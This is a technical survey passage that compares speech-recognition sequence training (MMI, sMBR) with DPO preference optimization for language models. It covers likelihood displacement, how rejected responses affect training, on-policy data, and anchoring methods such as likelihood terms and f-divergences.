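Replacing the Gaussians with a neural network lowered WER by 5.8 points, even though the Gaussian system already had discriminative training. Sequence training lowered it by another 1.2 to 1.6 points, depending on the criterion. The four criteria ranked in the same order on the test set, so the small advantage of sMBR may be real, but three of the four had identical results on the Switchboard calls.

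Even the 1.2-point gain for MMI overstates the benefit of training against competitors, because the step from cross-entropy to MMI changed the labels as well as the loss. The network's first frame labels came from a Gaussian system. Before sequence training, Veselý and colleagues used the cross-entropy network to produce new alignments as well as the lattices.

In their 110-hour experiment, the new labels alone gave about half of MMI's improvement. If the same were true on 300 hours, about 0.6 of MMI's 1.2 points would come from the criterion. But the labels' share varies, and it was smaller in Su and colleagues' experiments.

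A fair baseline for a discriminative loss is therefore likelihood training with the same new information. For DPO, this means further fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Comparing the DPO model only with the model it started from means crediting the rejected responses with any improvement that came from the chosen ones.

### Recurrent networks

Realignment mattered much less in the recurrent networks of Sak and colleagues (2014). The original labels came from a large feed-forward network, which had been trained on a network's labels. Sak and colleagues realigned the data with a trained recurrent network, then trained a new one from scratch on the new labels. The new network converged faster and had higher frame accuracy, but its WER was still 10.7%. After sMBR training, WER was 10.1% for the network with the old labels and 10.0% for the one with the new labels. Better labels therefore explain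 almost none of the gain from sMBR in this system, presumably because the original labels were already good.

In these networks, sMBR beat MMI by 0.5 points when training began from the best starting point, a gap about as small as those between criteria in feed-forward networks. Sak and colleagues declined to call sMBR inherently better, because too many other training settings could have favoured one criterion.

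*Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (2015) provides a further test because some of its networks were trained without fixed frame labels. These networks used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which sums the probabilities of all the ways to spread the correct labels over the frames, with blanks in between. The table shows WER on Google voice search with added noise. Unidirectional networks use the audio up to the current frame and a little beyond it, and bidirectional networks use the whole utterance.

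| First stage and output units | Unidirectional, before → after sMBR | Bidirectional, before → after sMBR |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, HMM states | 15.6% → 14.0% | 14.0% → 12.9% |
| CTC, phones | 15.5% → 14.2% | 14.1% → 12.7% |
| CTC, phones in context | 14.3% → 12.9% | 13.6% → 12.2% |

sMBR reduced errors by 8% to 10% in all six networks, whether or not the first stage had used fixed labels. A CTC network outputs each phone as a short spike of probability. Sequence training changed the probabilities but did not move the spikes, so better timing is an unlikely explanation for the gain in these networks.

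## Language-model experiments: rejected responses and the falling probability of chosen ones

Suppose a language model gives a chosen response a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2. If training multiplies both by 0.1, the DPO loss stays the same because the gap between the two log-ratios has not changed, but 0.72 of the probability has moved to responses that appear nowhere in the training data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result. If a model minimises the loss, scaling the probabilities of all responses in the data down by a common factor and spreading the freed probability over other responses in any way gives another minimiser.

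In practice, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss goes down, but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends up below its starting value. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

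### Why the chosen response can fall

DPO on a single pair would always raise the chosen response's score if the model could adjust each response's score separately, but responses share parameters. A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a hidden vector, then takes its dot product with each token's vector to get that token's score. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. A change in the hidden vector therefore changes every token's score.

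For example, suppose the hidden vector is (−1, 6) and the token vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". The first number in each token vector represents how strongly negative the word is. If we train the model to prefer "No" over "Never" by changing only the hidden vector, the DPO gradient moves it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 0). Moving half a unit in that direction changes the hidden vector to (−1.5, 6).

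| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 4 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Never (rejected) | 3 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.45 |

The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown from 1 to 1.5, so the loss has fallen. But "Never" is a stronger negation than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" points away from negation, and "Yes" gains the most.

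Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the general condition. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. One small DPO step changes the probability of the chosen response in proportion to

$$\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big).$$

The first term in the bracket is the effect of pushing the chosen response up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected one down. The second term is larger if the two gradients point in similar directions and $g_c$ is the shorter one. At the start of the example, the terms are 0.02 and 0.14. The first is small because the model already gives "No" a high probability, so its log-probability has little room to rise. Jian and colleagues also conclude that a step never lowers the chosen response's probability by more than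 the rejected one's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities, since the probability of "No" falls by 0.22 in the example and that of "Never" by only 0.14.

In longer responses, training also lowers the probability of rejected tokens in contexts where there is no chosen token to raise, because the two responses' tokens follow different text once they diverge. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected response contains the third. A gradient step on the scores (logits) raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the first score rises by 0.6 and the second by 0.3, so the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities grows from 2 to 2.7. Most of the probability taken from an unlikely token therefore goes to the token that was already most likely.

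In what researchers call the squeezing effect, DPO lowers the probability of every response except the most confident one (*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, 2026). *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small model, trained with DPO on Anthropic's HH preference data. The probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell while those of high-confidence outputs rose, and outputs that were already improbable lost a disproportionate amount of probability.

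Jian and colleagues used a single question, "11 × 12 = ?", to test which answers gain probability during DPO training. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and used five correct ones as chosen responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses. They left the model's most probable answer out of the training pairs. DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. Training can therefore strengthen an existing bias even when the chosen responses become more probable.

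### One-word answers

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicting training examples. Razin and colleagues removed all three factors. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the chosen one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the probability of the chosen word during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

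| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
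| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The size of the fall in a chosen response's probability does not indicate how harmful the fall is. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but other forms of the word became more likely. The harmful cases came from pairs of responses with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

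MMI would not fail in this way if "Yes" were on its list, because a fall in the correct transcript's posterior would worsen the criterion. The exact parallel is an output missing from the lattice, such as "cat" in the earlier example based on Wegmann's experiment.

### Which pairs cause the fall

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement before training. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

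$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as Jian and colleagues' condition, but it uses hidden vectors instead of gradients and reverses the sign. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ran DPO separately on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in subsets with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring subsets, it rose. Edit distance, which measures how much the text differs, did not predict displacement, so the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two responses matters more than the similarity of their wording. CHES also tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, so filtering by the raw score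 would favour long answers. A version normalised for length avoids this.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from a safety test. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. For each prompt they used from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model they were training. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response; otherwise, a reward model picked between the two. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

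DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on the test prompts. This happened even though no training pair had a compliant response preferred to a refusal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, as in the "No" and "Never" case but with whole sentences.

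Two further runs support this explanation. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. Using up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. Human-labelled pairs from a varied set of models caused no displacement either. However, training only on pairs with no refusal in either response also lowered the refusal rate, so the problem is not specific to rejecting refusals.

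Filtering on this scale removes at least 85% of the data. Chen and colleagues object that the discarded pairs still contain useful comparisons, which motivates their method. In speech recognition, dropping "bad" as a competitor to "bat" would defeat the purpose of training, but the lattice for "bat" also includes the other plausible words.

### Spillover between pairs

Real preference datasets contain thousands of pairs, and an update on one pair also affects the others. Kim and colleagues derive a rule for one DPO step. A response gains probability if it wins more of its comparisons in the data than the current model predicts, and loses probability if it wins fewer. The probability of a response outside the data doesn't change. The rule assumes that responses share no parameters, so chosen responses that never lose a comparison should always gain probability.

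Kim and colleagues' results for a single pair roughly agreed with this. The probability of the chosen response rose, that of the rejected one fell, and those of unrelated responses hardly moved, but the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose noticeably. After one step on a whole dataset, the probabilities of many chosen responses fell. They attribute this partly to similar responses moving together, since an update that lowers the probability of one rejected response also lowers those of similar chosen responses to other prompts.

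There is also a more innocent reason for a fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen responses. If they are typical samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) \le 0,$$

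where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. Any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own samples, including a change for the better. But chosen responses are a selection from those samples, or come from elsewhere, so "inevitably" is too strong. In Razin and colleagues' low-scoring subsets, they rose.

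Once a chosen response starts losing probability, it seems to keep losing it. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. In *LEANPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a steeper fall in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which answers questions about video, than in the text model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They suspect that video demands more model capacity, but comparing one model of each kind can't establish that.

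By late 2026, researchers often trained with an added likelihood term. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), this term largely suppressed the decline in the probability of chosen responses.

### How much does the rejected response contribute?

The logarithm gives the rejected response more influence on the loss than the chosen one. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The chosen response's log-ratio can rise to at most 0.92, when its probability reaches 1, while the rejected one's can fall without limit. If one model moves the pair to 0.9 and 0.05 and another moves it to 0.2 and 0.001, the gap between the log-ratios is 1.5 for the first model and 3.9 for the second. The DPO loss is therefore lower for the second model, even though it has halved the chosen response's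 probability.

Cho and colleagues saw the same tendency in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback, an extreme setting chosen to make the dynamics visible. The log-probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of the chosen one, and the total probability of the two also fell. They conclude that both the form of the loss and the use of fixed data contribute to the problem.

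A response that strongly influences the loss may not strongly influence the quality of the trained model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses independently. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt they collected five responses, ranked them with a reward model, and built preference pairs from different ranks. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the trained model's answers with a baseline model's and the score is corrected for length. The first dataset has about 4,600 prompts and the second about 41,600.

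| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the best responses alone | 18.7 | 35.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rank of the rejected response changed the result by at most 2.9 points, while changing the rank of the chosen response changed it by 10.7. In a separate test that kept the chosen responses the same, a wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

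The fair baseline for DPO is fine-tuning on the best responses alone, which achieved 23.1 of the 23.8 points that DPO gained on UltraFeedback and 6.0 of the 8.2 on Open Assistant 2. Rejected responses mattered more on other benchmarks. On UltraFeedback, DPO with the best and worst responses scored 77.4 for following precise instructions and 62.2 for truthfulness, while fine-tuning alone scored 74.1 and 57.1.

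Pan and colleagues also kept the best responses as chosen and sampled the rejected ones from the model during training. This scored 19.0 on Open Assistant 2 and 37.6 on UltraFeedback, close to fine-tuning. A model's probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. If all pairs have about the same weight, which holds for small $\beta$, the terms that lower the probability of rejected responses cancel on average, leaving only the term that raises the probability of chosen ones, as in fine-tuning. The cancellation requires ordinary samples, so it fails if a judge picks the worst of several.

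### Pairs from other models and pairs from the model itself

Su and colleagues' speech network improved much more when trained with lattices it had generated itself than with lattices from an older system. The evidence is mixed on whether language models benefit similarly from on-policy preference pairs.

Pan and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses in their data with on-policy ones. When the chosen responses were good, replacing 10% raised the AlpacaEval result from 34.5 to 39.4 and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2, though truthfulness fell by about 2 points. Varying the quality of the rejected responses changed the AlpacaEval result less, so the source of a rejected response seems to matter more than its rank. When the chosen responses were poor, replacing 10% added only 1.9 points.

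*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports better results with on-policy data for every preference method it compares. Losses without a reference model were unstable on data from other models and often made the model worse.

*InCo-DPO* (2025) found an exception when it trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on the best and worst of five responses, taken either from the model itself or from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The stronger model's pairs gave a significantly higher win rate. On-policy pairs did better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more training. A weak model may gain more from seeing better answers than it loses from training against responses it was unlikely to produce. Speech recognition avoids this trade-off because the correct transcript is the same whichever system makes the lattice.

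*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) holds the loss fixed and varies only the data source. It proposes that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference to open-ended writing.

On-policy data alone doesn't prevent displacement, which occurred even with Razin and colleagues' on-policy refusal pairs. But they sampled those pairs only once, before training began. When the model began to comply with unsafe requests, they added no new pairs with the compliant answers as rejected responses.

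### Refreshing the pairs

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often the pairs need refreshing. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the model's own responses. For offline DPO, the starting model generated them once. The other versions updated the generating model after every $s$ training steps. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. For open-ended requests, they paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 and NuminaMath test sets, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4o as the judge.

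| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 |

Refreshing the pairs nearly doubled the gain on Math500 and roughly quadrupled it on AlpacaEval. The exact interval made little difference within the ranges tested, although $s = 100$ was too unstable for the open-ended task. DPO with fresh pairs also matched GRPO, so the age of the data mattered more than the choice between these two losses. The large effect on open-ended requests seems at odds with the *SIMPLEMIX* hypothesis, but that hypothesis concerns responses from other models, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues' offline pairs came from an earlier version of the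 model being trained.

These gains are much larger than those from regenerating lattices in short speech experiments. One reason may be that a new lattice changes only the competitors, while a new preference pair also includes a new chosen response from an improved model. Kim and colleagues replaced only the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, using the reference model's best samples as scored by a reward model, and trained with DPO. They then repeated this with samples from the trained model. The first round beat DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons, and the second round beat the first in 52.1%. The second round beat DPO on the original data in 58.6%, although it also had more training. Better chosen responses therefore help, but these modest margins suggest that they don't fully explain Lanchantin and colleagues' results.

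Lanchantin and colleagues report that the log-probability of chosen responses did not fall much in their mathematics runs, and that adding a likelihood term brought no benefit. The first finding is partly true by construction, because a response just sampled from the current model is likely under that model. The finding doesn't show what happened to responses chosen earlier. However, the model's next-token distribution became much more concentrated in all the mathematics runs with refreshed data, and attempts to prevent this did not work reliably. Runs with a fixed reference model also had a greater risk of very short answers and a drop in accuracy.

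*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that most evidence that fresh data helps comes from tests with DPO or similar losses, so a better offline loss might narrow the difference. But the offline pairs still wouldn't include the model's new mistakes.

### One rejected response or many

Several losses use more than two responses per prompt, including two from 2023 that Liu and colleagues describe. RRHF penalises each pair of responses that the model orders differently from the ranking, and adds cross-entropy on the best response. PRO applies the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking, with average log-probabilities per token as scores and a scale that depends on the differences in reward.

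Lanchantin and colleagues used mathematics problems to test whether the number of responses matters. Their GroupDPO pairs every correct sample with every incorrect one and averages the DPO losses. It performed about the same as using one random pair per prompt, and combining it with the GRPO loss made no substantial difference.

The apparent conflict with Macherey's result for MCE, where replacing the sum over competitors with the strongest one lost more than half the improvement, arises because the two experiments reduce the list in different ways. Always using the strongest competitor excludes the others for as long as it stays strongest. Sampling an incorrect response at random gives a different competitor each time and picks the model's more frequent mistakes more often, so over many steps training covers much the same range as a long list, with more noise. A fixed dataset with one rejected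 response per prompt lacks this variety. The GroupDPO experiment used fresh samples, so it does not show that one rejected response per prompt is enough in a fixed dataset.

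## Language-model experiments: holding the model near likelihood training

I-smoothing and F-smoothing keep a recogniser near its first training stage by continuing to fit it to the correct transcripts. DPO's reference model looks like the same kind of safeguard, but it adds no data. It adds one constant per pair. Let $m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ be the lead of the chosen response under the model in training, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ its lead under the reference model. The gap in the DPO loss is then

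$$h = \beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}).$$

The gradient pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down, both with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-h)$. The reference model determines when this push fades but never reverses it. With I-smoothing, by contrast, a Gaussian's mean stops moving where the pull back to the likelihood estimate balances the discriminative push.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the push weaker but longer-lasting. At $h = 2$, the push has dropped to about a quarter of its initial strength. To reach $h = 2$, the lead has to grow by 4 if $\beta = 0.5$, by 20 if $\beta = 0.1$ and by 200 if $\beta = 0.01$.

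### What the reference model leaves unprotected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback penalises the KL divergence from the reference model, which is a sum over every possible response. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, cut this sum down to the set $S$ of responses in the preference data,

$$\sum_{y \in S} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y),$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is again the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, and derived exactly the same DPO loss.

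The shortened penalty can improve when the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response 0.6, the rejected one 0.2 and everything else 0.2. Dividing the first two by $e$, about 2.72, lowers them to 0.22 and 0.07 and raises the probability of everything else to 0.71. The shortened penalty drops from 0 to −0.29, which counts as an improvement, but the full divergence rises from 0 to 0.60 because it includes the other responses. Asadi and colleagues prove that the best model under the shortened penalty divides the probability of a response in the data by at least $e$ whenever some response outside the data has an equal or higher reward. This condition nearly always holds, because the data contains only two responses and there are countless others.

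The same loss follows from both penalties, so the proof shows that DPO permits this outcome, not that training must reach it. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, a larger $\beta$ kept the model closer to the reference model, as measured on its own samples. But the sum of the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses still fell sharply during DPO training. So $\beta$ can limit overall drift without keeping the chosen responses likely.

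### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

The reference model can also reduce a pair's weight too soon. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give an example with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model whose log-probability for the rejected response is 3 higher than for the chosen one. Once training has reduced this gap to 1, $h$ is 2 and the weight of the pair is only 0.12, although the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one under the trained model. Without the reference model, the weight would be 0.73.

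Such pairs made up about 45% of UltraFeedback, even under a reference model that had already had preference training with SimPO. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so some of these pairs may qualify only because the chosen response is longer.

The remedy, HyPO, replaces $m_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative. For those pairs, the loss becomes MMI over a list of two responses, with the model's own scaled log-probabilities as scores. Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint with DPO and with HyPO, using identical settings. The model gave the chosen response the higher probability in 55.9% of evaluation pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. A judge model preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons.

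The headline average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO also depends on adding a better reference model and a fixed margin. On AlpacaEval, the full method averaged 41.0 over four scores from two Llama-3 models, compared with 32.1 for DPO. Removing both additions lowered the average by 4.2 points, so a little over half of the gain came from the change to $m_{\text{ref}}$.

HyPO weakens the constraint to stay near the reference model only where that model disagrees with the preference label. If the label is wrong, HyPO trains the model more strongly towards the wrong response than DPO does, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. MMI has the same weakness when speech transcripts are wrong.

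### Adding the likelihood of the chosen response

A likelihood term supplies the data that the reference model lacks. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the log-probability per token of the chosen response to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

The upward push on the chosen log-probability is now $\beta\,\sigma(-h) + \alpha/|y_c|$, and the downward push on the rejected one is unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and a response of 200 tokens, DPO initially contributes 0.05 and the likelihood term 0.005. DPO's contribution shrinks as the pair separates, while the likelihood term's stays constant and becomes the larger of the two once $h$ exceeds about 2.9. For a response of 1,000 tokens, $h$ must reach about 4.6, so the likelihood term is weakest for long responses.

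This loss is the closest analogue of F-smoothing. Both mix a sequence criterion with cross-entropy on the same correct output, in a fixed proportion. Raising the likelihood of the chosen response takes probability from all other responses, including those outside the pair, just as the frame term in F-smoothing acts on states that the lattice omits. SLiC-HF, a preference loss from 2023, already had this structure. As Liu and colleagues describe it, SLiC-HF requires the chosen response to lead by a set margin and adds cross-entropy on a response from either the fine-tuning data or the model's top-ranked candidates.

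Pang and colleagues tested the likelihood term on reasoning problems with known answers. Llama-2-70B-chat produced 20 or 30 solutions to each problem, and each pair combined a solution that reached the right answer with one that did not. The table shows accuracy after one round of training. GSM8K contains school maths problems, ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH contains competition maths problems.

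| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On all three tasks, the combined loss gained at least as much as the sum of the separate gains from fine-tuning and DPO. Fine-tuning first and then running DPO worked much less well. DPO undid about half of the benefit of fine-tuning on GSM8K and all of it on MATH. The likelihood term therefore has to be present during preference training. This matches the success of lattice-free MMI with a cross-entropy branch throughout training.

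The best mixing weight is less certain. Pang and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. They chose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, but report accuracy only for those values. Cho and colleagues found that training behaved well at $\alpha = 1$ but produced extreme losses at $\alpha = 10$. Their likelihood term is not divided by length, so the same $\alpha$ anchors the model much more strongly. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the likelihood push at $\alpha = 1$ is already 20 times DPO's initial push.

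### When the likelihood term hurts

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports the opposite result for some models. It trains Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, using a version of DPO whose loss excludes the interpreter's messages. One experiment started from a model fine-tuned on the task for three epochs, and another from a model fine-tuned for only 100 steps. The first row for each model gives its results before DPO.

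| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes of fine-tuning | None | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| | Three rounds of DPO | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| | The same with a likelihood term | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps of fine-tuning | None | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| | One round of DPO | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| | The same with a likelihood term | 61.0 | 30.1 |

The likelihood term helped the undertrained model and hurt the well-trained one. Undertraining would also explain the large benefit in Pang and colleagues' experiment, because Llama-2-70B-chat had not been fine-tuned on those tasks. Speech recognisers similarly did best when cross-entropy training had converged before the switch to sequence training. A likelihood term may help partly by completing the earlier likelihood training during preference optimization.

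The run with the likelihood term kept chosen responses more likely but reached a lower accuracy than the run without it. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probability of the chosen responses was −126 with the term and −166 without it. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the term concentrating the model on too few solutions, which leaves less variety in the pairs for the next round. Lanchantin and colleagues, who refreshed their pairs often, also found no benefit from a likelihood term.

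### Anchors that act only after a fall

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the likelihood term as a constraint that keeps the average log-probability of chosen responses above some floor while training minimises the DPO loss. With a fixed $\alpha$, however, the term keeps acting to raise that average even when it is safely above the floor, where a true constraint would have no effect.

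DPO-Positive, the loss introduced with the Smaug models in 2024, comes closer to such a floor. It subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function if the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$h_{+} = \beta\Big(\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\,-\Delta(y_c)\big)\Big).$$

In the earlier case, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 3 and the rejected one's by 10, with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's gradients are +0.033 for the chosen response and −0.033 for the rejected one. With $\lambda = 5$, DPO-Positive's are +0.41 and −0.07, so it mainly raises the chosen response. If the chosen response's log-probability had risen, the two losses would be identical. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the motive for DPO-Positive was DPO's loss of accuracy on pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits.

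Other methods keep the likelihood term and drop the reference model. ORPO adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, based on the ratio between the odds, $p/(1-p)$, of the chosen and rejected responses. CPO combines the likelihood of the chosen response with $-\log\sigma(\beta\,m_\theta)$, which is MMI over two candidates. This mix of likelihood and MMI makes CPO the nearest match to the H-criterion.

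In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, CPO had a lower length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval than DPO in all four settings, from 34.9 against 35.1 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model to 13.1 against 22.6 for a Mistral model with only basic fine-tuning. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended requests, CPO beat DPO for the instruction-tuned Mistral model (21.0 against 15.4) but not in the other three settings. SimPO, which has neither a reference model nor a likelihood term, beat DPO on both benchmarks in every setting. The evidence for the likelihood term is thus much weaker for open-ended requests than for reasoning problems.

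### Changing the divergence

Another approach changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. Let $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. An f-divergence averages a function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses, and KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. The DPO loss keeps its form, but the score of a response becomes $\beta f'(t)$.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* derives two conditions on $f$. The slope of $f$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, or the derivation of a DPO-like loss fails. The minimum of $f$ must also lie at $t = 1$ or above, or the loss allows an optimum that lowers the probability of both responses, as in Asadi and colleagues' proof. KL divergence fails the second condition because $t \log t$ has its minimum at $t = 1/e$.

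The paper's proposed loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which satisfies both. The score is $\beta \log t / t$, which is DPO's score with $\beta$ divided by $t$. If a chosen response's probability falls to a tenth of its original value, the effective $\beta$ becomes ten times as large, and the loss resists a further fall.

The table shows how often a judge preferred summaries from the trained model to those from its starting point, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. $\chi$PO is an earlier variant that adds a squared term to the KL divergence.

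| Passes through the data | DPO | $\chi$PO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but hardly improved on the starting model. Its formula suggests why. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in these runs, a rejected response that falls to a hundredth of its original probability has a score of −4.6, which nearly satisfies the loss. Under DPO, its log-probability would have to fall by 460 to reach the same score. Part of SquaredPO's stability therefore comes from a loss that stops pushing the probability down after a much smaller drop, and DPO with a larger $\beta$ might also have been more stable.

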